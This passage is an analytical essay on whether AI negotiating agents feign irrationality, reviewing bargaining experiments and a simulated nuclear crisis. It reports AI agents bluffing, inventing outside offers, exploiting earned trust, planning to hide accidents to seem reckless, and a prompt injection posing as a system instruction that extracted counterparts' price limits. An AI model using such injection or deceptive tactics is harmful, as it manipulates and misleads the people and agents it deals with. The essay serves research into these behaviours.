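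The false claim about scissors is also the closest these experiments come to feigned confusion. A player who doesn't know the rules of rock-paper-scissors looks incompetent, and here that was to the agent's advantage. But the agent may simply have been lying to a partner that didn't check the rule, or it may have been confused itself. If it stated the rule correctly whenever it held the winning hand and got it wrong only when it held the losing one, it probably wasn't confused. Even then, a lie meant to persuade the partner that scissors beat rock would not count as feigned irrationality, because the agent would have to gain from seeming unable to understand the rule.

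### A madman in the supply chain

Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) report that their agents adopted a madman strategy. *Sharing is caring* simulates a factory that supplies a retailer, with a separate reward-trained agent running each business. In three versions, the factory told the retailer its true stock, reported nothing, or reported a random number, which the researchers call lying. In a fourth, the factory could choose among these each day. The researchers, citing Haldeman and McManus, compare the resulting mixture to the madman strategy because irrational behaviour can confuse an opponent.

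The factory's earnings don't support the comparison. In half of the experiments each business was rewarded only for its own results, and in the other half it was also penalized when the other business ran out of stock.

| Customer demand and reward | Always honest | Always silent | Always lying | Free to mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, own results only | 1,693 | 1,696 | 1,711 | 1,672 |
| High, with shared penalties | 1,636 | 1,653 | 1,719 | 1,651 |
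| Low, own results only | 72 | 43 | −6 | 46 |
| Low, with shared penalties | 110 | 5 | −10 | 34 |

The factory that could mix policies could have copied the best one by following it every day, but it never earned as much as that policy did. In the first setting, it lied 41 percent of the time, stayed silent 40 percent and told the truth 19 percent, and it earned less than all three fixed policies. When demand was low and each business looked after only itself, it still lied 40 percent of the time, although constant lying was the only policy that lost money.

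This looks like an agent that hadn't finished learning. Wang and colleagues write that the factory could not reach a consistent strategy, and they find it strange that its mixing seemed to help the retailer instead. In the high-demand settings, the retailer did best when the factory mixed.

The setup leaves little room for feigned irrationality. The factory makes no demands and has no threat to make believable. The simulation generates its random reports, so it cannot choose a lie that would serve its interests. Its behaviour comes from training, but there is no sign that it hides a more reasonable policy or tries to profit from seeming unreasonable.

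### Becoming tough instead of acting tough

Reward training resembles natural selection, because behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common. The political scientists Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff have modelled bargaining in which evolution favours irrationally tough bargainers. Toughness hurts them when talks collapse into a fight, but it also brings better offers from opponents who want to avoid one. Tough bargainers multiply if they gain more from the better offers than they lose in the fights.

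*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion can't be where evolution ends up, although it can help cooperation get started. As a successful strategy spreads, its users meet each other more often, and two extorters earn only the payoff from mutual defection. Tough bargainers may therefore last if they can still strike deals with each other, but they won't if they always deadlock.

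Developers could easily miss this problem. If a company trains a buying agent against compliant sellers, the agent may seem to perform very well until it faces equally stubborn agents from other companies. Training against tougher partners reduces the risk. The seller that Liu and colleagues trained against hard-bargaining buyers still made a deal in most of its games.

In Little and Zeitzoff's model the tough types really are tough, and so is an agent whose training has removed every other response. Such an agent may be more convincing than a pretender because it has no bluff for an opponent to expose, but it also can't back down when toughness fails. Nixon could let his November 1969 deadline for North Vietnam pass without carrying out his threat. In a game of chicken, an agent that has only learned to drive straight will crash into the first opponent that does the same.

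## Language models told to beg, insult or be warm

The language models that learned to haggle by trial and error stayed calm. A persona prompt can produce a raging or pleading negotiator more quickly. An agent that obeys such a prompt isn't feigning irrationality in the sense used here, but experiments with these prompts can show whether the tactic works. If it does, people have a reason to request it, and reward training would strengthen it in any model that happened to try it.

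### What anger does to human bargainers

Psychologists had already tested similar displays on people. In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead had students sell mobile phones over a computer to a buyer that was really a program. It made everyone the same offers and varied only its messages, telling some sellers that their offer had made it angry, telling others that it was happy with their offer, and telling the rest nothing about emotions. Sellers conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one. They inferred from the anger that the buyer was close to its limit, and the effect disappeared when the buyer made large concessions.

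Feigned anger can count as feigned irrationality, but these sellers didn't need to believe the buyer was out of control for the anger to work. It affected them much as the trained buyer's false claim, "I can go no higher," affected its seller.

Sinaceur and Tiedens found in *Get mad and get more than even* (2006) that anger won larger concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. This fits the haggling models, in which pretending to be stubborn fails against someone who can do better elsewhere.

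The closest laboratory equivalent of Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer is a bargainer whose mood keeps changing. Sinaceur, Adam, Van Kleef and Galinsky tested such bargainers in *The advantages of being unpredictable* (2013). In one experiment, pairs negotiated face to face, and one member either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. Their counterparts conceded more to changing moods than to steady anger, and felt less in control of the outcome. If that feeling produces the concessions, the tactic should work less well on national leaders, who tend to overestimate how much they control.

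Faking anger can also backfire. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef found that negotiators who showed anger they didn't feel were trusted less than neutral ones and faced higher demands. An AI agent that bargains in writing may avoid this problem, because it has no face or voice to reveal that the anger is fake.

### Begging and insults in NegotiationArena

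Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, tried emotional tactics on language models. They built NegotiationArena, a platform on which two models bargain by exchanging messages and formal offers. It offers three kinds of game:

- In the ultimatum game, one player holds $100 and the two negotiate how to split it over several turns. If they don't agree, both get nothing.
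- In the exchange game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each tries to end up with as many units as possible.
- In the sale game, a seller whose product cost 40 units of play money meets a buyer who is willing to pay 60.

For the emotional tests, player 1 was always an ordinary copy of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Player 2 was also GPT-4, with either no persona, a desperate one or a cunning one. The desperate persona was told to "fake being desperate" and beg. The cunning persona was told to be sly and also instructed, "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." Each pairing played each game 80 times.

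Pretending to be desperate raised the agent's payoff by as much as 20 percent. Insults had a more mixed effect. In the ultimatum game, an ordinary player 2 almost never got more than half the money, while the cunning one got the larger share in 82 percent of the games that ended in an unequal split. But its average payoff was about $49, nearly the same as without the persona, because some games ended without a deal and it got nothing. In one game that Bianchi and colleagues quote, the cunning agent got $65. If that was typical of its deals, about a quarter of its games ended with nothing.

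### Why GPT-4 gave way

The insults may not have caused the better deals. In the quoted game, player 1 offered an even split, and the cunning agent mocked the offer and demanded at least $70. An ordinary GPT-4 in the same position described half the money as "a very generous initial offer" and accepting it as the rational choice. The persona made the agent rude, but it also made the agent refuse an offer it would otherwise have taken. A polite agent told to hold out for more than half might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

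GPT-4's own bargaining habits also favoured anyone who made a large demand and repeated it. In the sale game, its next price tended to be close to the average of the last two prices proposed. If player 1 bargained this way in the ultimatum game after offering $50 and facing a demand for $70, it would offer $60, and then $65 if the demand stayed at $70.

This habit sometimes made no economic sense. When the experimenters gave a buyer a budget about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer countered the seller's opening price with a *higher* one in 41 percent of games. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned to associate negotiating with meeting in the middle, whether or not it suited the situation.

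The success of begging is harder to explain strategically. A desperate player seems likely to accept anything, so in the ultimatum game a selfish player 1 who believed the begging should have offered less. GPT-4 may have responded to the appeal itself, as a sympathetic person would, or it may have moved toward whatever number came with the appeal. If the appeal itself worked, the tactic depends on how developers have trained the counterpart to treat people in need, and it could stop working with the next model.

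Real confusion also won concessions. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, sometimes proposed illegal trades. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered a fair split and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible exchange of money. While correcting the mistake twice, GPT-4 changed its own offer and ended up giving away most of the $100.

GPT-3.5 wasn't pretending, because it made similar mistakes when they didn't help it. Still, an agent that looked unable to follow the rules did better than a competent one could have expected to. Bianchi and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use such errors to manipulate other models. A capable agent that did this on its own initiative would meet all three conditions for feigning irrationality without making a threat or displaying emotion.

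### A tournament of personalities

Only one side had a persona in NegotiationArena, but both sides had one in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then faced one another in 180,098 negotiations.

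In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so any difference between them came from the prompts. The organisers also told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the participant's advice. They awarded prizes for the agent's own gains, the joint gains, the impression left on the other side, and speed.

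The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious price. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with the model's.

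The next table uses the study's estimates to show how earnings changed when an agent's prompt scored 50 points higher on one scale and the same on the other. Earnings are in dollars for the table and chair games, and in points for the contract games. An agent that reached no deal earned nothing in the dollar games and 500 points in the contract games.

| Negotiation | Deals reached | Average earnings | Warmer by 50, all games | Warmer by 50, deals only | More dominant by 50, all games | More dominant by 50, deals only |
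|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | 68% | $28 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 69% | 1,634 | +112 | −33 | No clear effect | +28 |
| Rental | 63% | 1,900 | +226 | −90 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents usually settled for slightly worse terms, but they made up for it by reaching more deals. In the rental game, an agent 50 points colder than average would earn 90 more points per deal but 226 fewer points overall. Those figures imply that it would reach a deal in about 51 percent of its negotiations, compared with 63 percent for the average agent. At that rate, it would need to earn about 530 more points per deal than the average agent to match its overall score.

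In all four exercises, an agent's coldness reduced its counterpart's earnings even more than its own. In the rental game, an agent earned about 325 fewer points when its counterpart was 50 points colder. Lewis and colleagues' tough agent similarly hurt its human partners.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one of the most ruthless agents, "The Art of the Deal", which a participant told to use "ruthless tactics" because only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to gain much for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did better. Its prompt put building rapport first, but also told it to use everything it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal.

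### Firmness, hostility and satisfaction

Dominance is the nearest thing in the competition to a hard-bargaining act. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to end in deadlock. But the study's main estimates, which account for warmth, show no clear effect of dominance on the chance of a deal in any of the four exercises, while a lack of warmth was clearly associated with failure to reach one. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

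A firm but friendly agent could therefore gain from its firmness without putting others off. An agent that insults its opponent combines high dominance with very low warmth, and by these estimates it would lose more from failed deals than it gained from better ones. The competition didn't measure rage directly, so this prediction extrapolates to more extreme behaviour than most prompts specified.

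Warmer agents also tended to have more satisfied counterparts. After each negotiation, the agents rated how fair and pleasant it had been, using a standard questionnaire with a seven-point scale. Fifty more points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by a quarter to half a point. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, the increase was at most about 0.02 points. Almost every deal got a rating near 5.7 regardless of how the agents had behaved, while failed chair negotiations averaged about 3.4.

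So the AI counterparts seem to have based their ratings far more on the outcome than on the other side's manners. A person insulted into a deal might well give a lower score. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the method by having an AI agent read transcripts of negotiations that people had already rated. The agent's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, so they reflected people's feelings to some extent but missed much of what shaped them.

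The effects in the competition were also small, with warmth and dominance together explaining at most about 1 percent of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. Participants chose their own prompts, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, someone who thinks about rapport may also give clearer advice about prices.

Among the 157 participants who entered both rounds, prompts became colder and more dominant after the first set of results, even though warmer agents had earned more. If users choose personas by instinct, some will ask for hostile negotiators whether or not hostility gets better results.

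### An easier way to exploit an AI counterpart

"Inject+Voss", one of the agents that gained the most value for itself, used prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions meant to take over the model that reads it. Its message would be unlikely to fool a person. It looked like a system instruction, asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening price to its final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Many counterparts revealed their limits, and Inject+Voss then objected to any price worse than the limit it had learned.

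Someone who wants to exploit an easily manipulated AI counterpart therefore has less reason to feign anger. Anger is an indirect way to find out how far the other side will go, and a request in the right format revealed this directly. However, Inject+Voss was in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. Developers can train models to resist such messages, which may make emotional pressure relatively more attractive.

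GPT-4o-mini was easy to influence in other ways too. In one chair negotiation, where the buyer never showed any anger, a seller with a very warm prompt asked for $100. The buyer replied that a local shop sold a similar chair for $120 and asked for a price closer to that. This was an argument for paying more, but the seller dropped to $90, then $85, and finally accepted $80.

### Yielding and lying without a persona

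Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested how small OpenAI models bargain without an assigned emotional role. Each model negotiated the price of a house against a copy of itself 100 times. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's limit, so the buyer got the entire gain.

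Some sellers disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. When the researchers changed the deadlines and outside options, the models often conceded more when their bargaining position was strong than when it was weak. If a model yields this readily to an ordinary low offer, a concession after an outburst is weak evidence that the outburst caused it.

Models in the same experiment did invent tactics of their own. OpenAI's o4-mini made up an outside offer about 7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano about 5 percent, compared with 3 percent for people. Made-up offers were more common when the researchers removed background information about the house and local market. With 100 negotiations per model, these differences are too small to rank the models or to show that they lie more than people do.

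No persona asked for these invented offers, but like the false limits in the training experiments, they are ordinary bluffs.

These results come from small models that are now well out of date. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models did not negotiate better, but *PieArena* (2026) found that later agents performed at the level of business-school students on cases from negotiation courses. That comparison drew on 167 sessions between people and a much larger set of games between models.

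Newer models may also depend less on the prompt. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents based on the company's Claude models traded books on employees' behalf. The researchers re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Yale University has announced an analysis of which of five leading models wins in 15,000 simulated negotiations, and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or the winner.

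### Do AI counterparts respond as people do?

With both kinds of counterpart, it seems that hostility can bring better terms but also drives some counterparts away. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold or disrespectful. Sinaceur and Tiedens found a similar condition in people. Curhan's point could help explain why insults at least broke even in the ultimatum game, where player 1 had no alternative, while coldness lost money in the MIT competition, where every agent had one.

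People and models may still give way for different reasons. People in the phone experiment inferred the buyer's limit from its anger. GPT-4 may have done the same, or it may have moved toward the middle as it did with any demand. The small models used bargaining power erratically, which suggests that they, at least, often failed to work out what the other side was in a position to do.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models preferred safe trades that the other side was likely to accept, whereas people made concessions for fairness. A model with that preference might give in to a furious opponent just to avoid ending with no deal, which can look like submission. The same study included programs that calculated probabilities and made aggressive proposals. The other side often rejected these proposals, but the programs earned the most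 overall, so a tough bargainer can profit without any emotional display if it judges the risk of refusal well.

None of these AI experiments separated emotion from offers as the phone experiment did. An agent prompted to be cunning or ruthless changes both its messages and its prices. To test whether the anger itself matters, researchers could script identical offers to current models and change only the tone, from calm to furious to pleading. They could also test alternating moods, since changing moods were what made people feel they were losing control.

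Repeated negotiations between the same agents would be a harder test. Every negotiation in the MIT competition was a single encounter, so no agent had to deal again with someone it had insulted, and none could learn that an opponent's rage always ended in compromise. An AI negotiator that keeps transcripts of earlier negotiations could check for that pattern before answering the first angry message.

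## Three language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The madman theory was made for threats that would ruin the threatener as well as the target, and none of the bargaining games contained one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, who could make such threats. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its private notes that its unpredictability was a tool, and it played more erratically than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI agent might adopt a madman strategy, but Payne had written a profile for each leader, and one described such a strategy.

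Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had already tested five language models in wargames. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare outliers. Payne wanted to know how models build and use a reputation, so he had them face the same opponent for many turns and recorded their reasoning.

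### How the game worked

Payne based the two fictional states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has far more nuclear warheads, and State Beta has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

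Each turn, both models went through the same three steps:

1. Reflection: the model assessed the crisis, the opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. Forecast: it predicted the opponent's next action and estimated the risk of a miscalculation.
3. Decision: it declared a public signal of what it would do, chose a private action and explained the choice. The action didn't have to match the signal.

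The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centres. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a first tactical strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850.

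Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals only after the turn was over, so a signal could influence only later turns. Each model could see the opponent's last five signals and actions, and major betrayals stayed on the record longer.

Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose an action that scored 125 or more, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The affected model learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the harsher action.

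### Gemini's reputation for unpredictability

The next table sets Gemini beside its rivals. The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Turns in which its action matched its signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings of its signals: "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |
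| Opponents' ratings of its signals: "not credible" | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All wins | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Gemini wrote in one game, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." In another note it claimed to know when it was "performing for the cameras" and when it was making a cold-blooded move. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for his university's website, Payne (2026) says that Gemini borrowed heavily from Nixon's madman theory.

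But Nixon wanted his enemies to take his threats more seriously, and Gemini's behaviour gave its opponents little reason to do that. It did clearly more than it had announced on 24 percent of turns and clearly less on 26 percent, so a rival that heard a threat had about as much reason to expect something milder as something worse. Gemini seemed unpredictable about everything, and McManus expects that kind of reputation to harm a leader.

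A madman strategy also needs a threat to support, and Gemini made few explicit ones. Of the 285 threats Payne counted of the form "if you do this, I will do that", GPT-5.2 made 241, Claude 34 and Gemini 10. In one game against GPT-5.2, Gemini did threaten to launch everything at the other side's cities, adding that "we either win together or perish together", as a leader trying to look indifferent to his own ruin might. But Gemini wrote this on the last turn before the deadline, too late for GPT-5.2 to read it and respond, and GPT-5.2 won.

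The win counts are weak evidence that unpredictability made Gemini lose games. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each won three of their games against each other, and Gemini fell behind only because it lost five of its six games to Claude. A player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer out of twelve about one time in five. Gemini was also the worst forecaster of the three, which alone could have made it lose games. Its predictions missed the opponent's next action by an average of 149 points on Payne's scale, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2.

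### Accidents and the "madman" window

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and gave the models an unplanned chance to seem reckless. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the escalation "provides a 'madman' window", because State Beta might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. After another, Gemini wrote that the accident had probably convinced Beta "that I am more risk-prone than I actually am", and that it would use this "madman" perception to secure its gains. Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

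In one game, Claude also identified the opposite danger, that its accident might have revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose. Presumably its deliberate moves looked mild by comparison.

The instructions invited the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none ever did. Opponents usually blamed the leader's character for the escalation. After Claude escalated by accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias".

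Keeping quiet about an accident is an unusual way to feign irrationality, because the harsh act really happened and the leader only withholds the explanation. If the leader doesn't admit that the wrong missile went off, the enemy can mistake a fault in the machinery for recklessness. That serves a madman strategy better than admitting the fault, because an opponent may expect a reckless leader to do it again.

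GPT-5.2's remark seems inconsistent with its score of 0 percent for using unpredictability as a strategy. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, since one remark in roughly 280 decisions would be 0.4 percent. Payne doesn't explain how he chose which turns to count, so he may also have left out remarks about accidents. Either way, the score doesn't show that the idea never appeared in GPT-5.2's responses.

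Payne's note places Gemini's remark on turn 16 of its game against itself, but he says elsewhere that this game lasted nine turns. One of the two must be wrong, which matters because the remark is among the best evidence in the study. Payne also doesn't report whether opponents gave way more often after an accident than after a deliberate escalation, so the paper doesn't show whether accidents ever created a "madman" window.

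### Winning by surprise

Claude used a different kind of deception and won more games than Gemini. When it chose actions that scored below 200, they matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Its actions exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time between 200 and 500, and 60 percent of the time above 500. Payne concludes that Claude built up trust while little was at stake and exploited it later. In a note that supports this conclusion, Claude wrote that opponents probably expected more restraint, and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation".

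The percentages exaggerate the pattern, though. Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are less than 50 points apart on his scale. The conventional options are close together, so a model could announce that it was recalling its ambassador (10), send troops on raids across the border (50), and still be counted as matching. From 125 upwards, neighbouring options are at least 50 points apart, so any difference counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action chosen exaggerates the pattern further. Even a player that departed from its signals at random would seem to exceed them most often on the turns when it acted most harshly.

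GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude might not anticipate how others would read its choices, or else that "they cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway". Claude therefore appeared irrational to at least one opponent, but nothing in its quoted notes suggests that it wanted to. A madman strategy also needs rivals to expect the worst, whereas Claude gained when its rivals expected too little from it.

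GPT-5.2 also won by surprise, but only when it faced a deadline. Without one, it usually announced restraint and then acted with restraint, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale. If its six wins had been spread randomly across the twelve games, the chance of all six falling in deadline games would have been about 3 percent.

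The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the games with a deadline also had more desperate scenarios. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

In either case, GPT-5.2 gave sober reasons for escalating. When it was behind on the last turn of one game, it noted that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also found, in a separate set of simulations, that sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional campaign. A player that gambles because it is losing may be reckless, but it is not feigning recklessness.

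Payne's account of GPT-5.2's most dramatic betrayal conflicts with other parts of his paper. In a game about the survival of its regime, GPT-5.2 signalled an action of 350 on turn 18 but took one of only 80. For turn 19, Payne lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, which is all-out nuclear war. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it had signalled, and an accident raised the action to 1,000. Several of Payne's notes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in this game and one other. Elsewhere he says that accidents caused it both times, and that only Gemini ever chose all-out war deliberately. If his figures on signals and actions also include accidental escalation, some of the apparent deception was due to chance.

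### Why opponents seldom backed down

Nuclear moves in the tournament rarely made the opponent back down. Payne found 268 cases in which a model took a nuclear-level action and the game continued long enough to show the response, and the opponent reduced its own level of escalation in 25 percent of them. After actual nuclear strikes, at or above the tactical threshold, it did so 18 percent of the time. An appendix gives 14 percent, or four cases out of 28, for what seems to be the same measure. Payne's summary and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both give 25 percent as the rate after nuclear use, but that figure also covers milder moves, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

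If madness made threats more effective, Gemini's nuclear strikes should have made opponents back down more often than Claude's. Gemini's strikes did so in one case out of nine, Claude's in one out of 12 and GPT-5.2's in two out of seven. These numbers are far too small to rank the models. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 may have done better because nobody expected a nuclear strike from it.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to full surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it reduced its level of escalation. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

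The scoring helps explain this. Each turn, the side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A model that stood down in response to a nuclear threat therefore lost territory and might lose everything. One that matched the threat kept its territory, although both sides' forces suffered.

Payne's scenarios described nuclear war as a catastrophe, but his scoring made it little worse for a player than an ordinary defeat, whereas a crash in Chicken is much worse than swerving. A model playing to win had good reason to keep going even if it believed its opponent was mad. The low rates therefore can't show whether opponents saw through Gemini's act or believed it and kept going anyway.

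Payne also doesn't report how often models de-escalated when nobody had made a nuclear move. Without that comparison, the 25 percent rate could mean that nuclear moves discouraged opponents slightly, provoked them or made no difference. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of the explicit conditional threats, almost the same rate.

### What the models knew about their leaders

The strongest reason to doubt that Gemini invented its strategy is that the profile it received when it played State Beta nearly defines feigned irrationality. The profile describes Premier Beta, an experienced party leader of humble origins, evidently modelled on Khrushchev. He is known for "unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing", and he makes dramatic gestures but is "ultimately calculating".

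The profile closely resembles Gemini's notes. Gemini wrote that it intentionally used its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, and the profile gives "Intuitive with bravado" as the premier's decision-making style. Gemini also wrote that it separated its public ideological fervour from its private pragmatic calculations, and the profile mentions both fervour and pragmatism. Gemini wrote this on the first turn, before it had done anything that could have earned it a reputation. Payne's summary quotes Gemini as writing "the pragmatic needs of my state", but the paper has "the pragmatic needs of State Beta", so readers of the summary miss a clue to the role Gemini was playing.

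Claude wrote much the same when it had the same role. Payne's first example of Gemini treating unpredictability as an asset is a remark that its "unpredictable reputation" would keep the other side guessing. But Payne's own note to the passage attributes the remark to Claude, which was playing Premier Beta against a copy of itself.

The instructions for the model playing Alpha also included an intelligence assessment that described Beta's leader as "experienced but erratic", with low predictability and a "dangerously high" tolerance of risk. When GPT-5.2 called Gemini erratic on the third turn of one game, it cited the "leadership profile" and repeated the phrase "dangerously high", although Payne writes that the models' opinions of one another emerged organically. The assessment may explain some of the distrust of Gemini, but a player whose actions match its signals only half the time would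 be distrusted anyway.

Payne answers the objection in an appendix. He had each model play both leaders, and he says each kept its distinctive style on both sides. He also argues that if the profiles had determined the results, models with the same profile should have behaved alike. Instead, Claude escalated steadily, GPT-5.2 held back until it faced a deadline, and Gemini was volatile.

The second argument is right that the profile alone didn't produce the tactic, since GPT-5.2 also played Premier Beta and hardly ever described unpredictability as a strategy. But the profile may still have been necessary. The difference reveals something about the two models, but it doesn't show that either came up with the tactic on its own. Gemini may simply have been more willing to act out the profile.

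Payne claims that each style persisted on both sides, which would be a better answer, but he gives no figures for it. If Gemini made half its decisions as Beta, its overall rate of 29 percent could mean 29 percent in each role, or 58 percent as Beta and none as Alpha. The first would suggest that Gemini tends to use the tactic whatever its role, and the second that it was following its instructions. Payne has published his code and full results, so anyone could count the turns for each role.

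There is other evidence that a role can affect how aggressively a model plays. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that models escalated most when they played the United States.

An earlier study partly supports Payne. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. As Payne summarises the results, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this ruined them, and Claude adapted flexibly. These were older versions of the models, so the similar pattern in the nuclear crisis suggests that each company's models have lasting tendencies. But Gemini's tendency was ruthlessness, and the earlier study doesn't show a habit of seeming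 mad, because a player that reliably exploits cooperators and punishes defectors is quite easy to predict.

### Was any model feigning?

Gemini's notes as Premier Beta meet the purpose condition because they give keeping the opponent guessing as the reason for being unpredictable. The notes also describe concealment, with calm calculation behind the bravado, but Gemini's behaviour gives this less support. Payne compares Gemini with Nixon and doubts whether either was as calculating as they thought they were. If Gemini had a steadier strategy underneath, its moves should have served some aim that its signals hid, and Payne doesn't show that they did. The origin condition fails, or at least can't be shown to hold, because the instructions supplied both the bravado and the calculation.

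The remarks about accidents are better evidence. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both wrote them while playing State Alpha, whose president is cautious, intellectual and deliberative. Nothing in that profile suggests that the president should seem mad. Gemini also acknowledged that the impression was false, writing that Beta would think it more prone to risk than it was. Payne had created the accidents and asked the models to consider what to tell the other side, but the models themselves came up with the idea of staying silent to seem like a madman. They probably drew it from their training data, which the origin condition allows.

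These remarks are a few sentences out of about 780,000 words. To show that the plan guided the model's behaviour, Payne would need to compare turns that followed an accident with similar turns that did not. The models wrote their assessments before choosing an action and received them again when they chose, so the reasoning could have influenced the choice. It may also have been just part of the role.

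Claude and GPT-5.2 hid their intentions on some turns, and their surprise attacks count as deception about plans, like the false limits in the haggling experiments. But neither model gained by seeming less rational than it was, apart from GPT-5.2's one remark about its accident.

### What critics and later experiments add

Much of the published criticism concerns the violence of the games rather than the madman strategy, but it affects both. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make actions harsher. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the games. The post also objects that Payne counts those accidents in his totals of the models' actions, and that he cites GPT-5.2's willingness to go to the top of the scale when it had never chosen to. Each accident ended its game, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to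 explain or reverse it.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept defeat or wind down a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private. A model trained on public documents therefore learns mostly from the exaggeration. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models can teach researchers about models but little about how people would fight a nuclear war.

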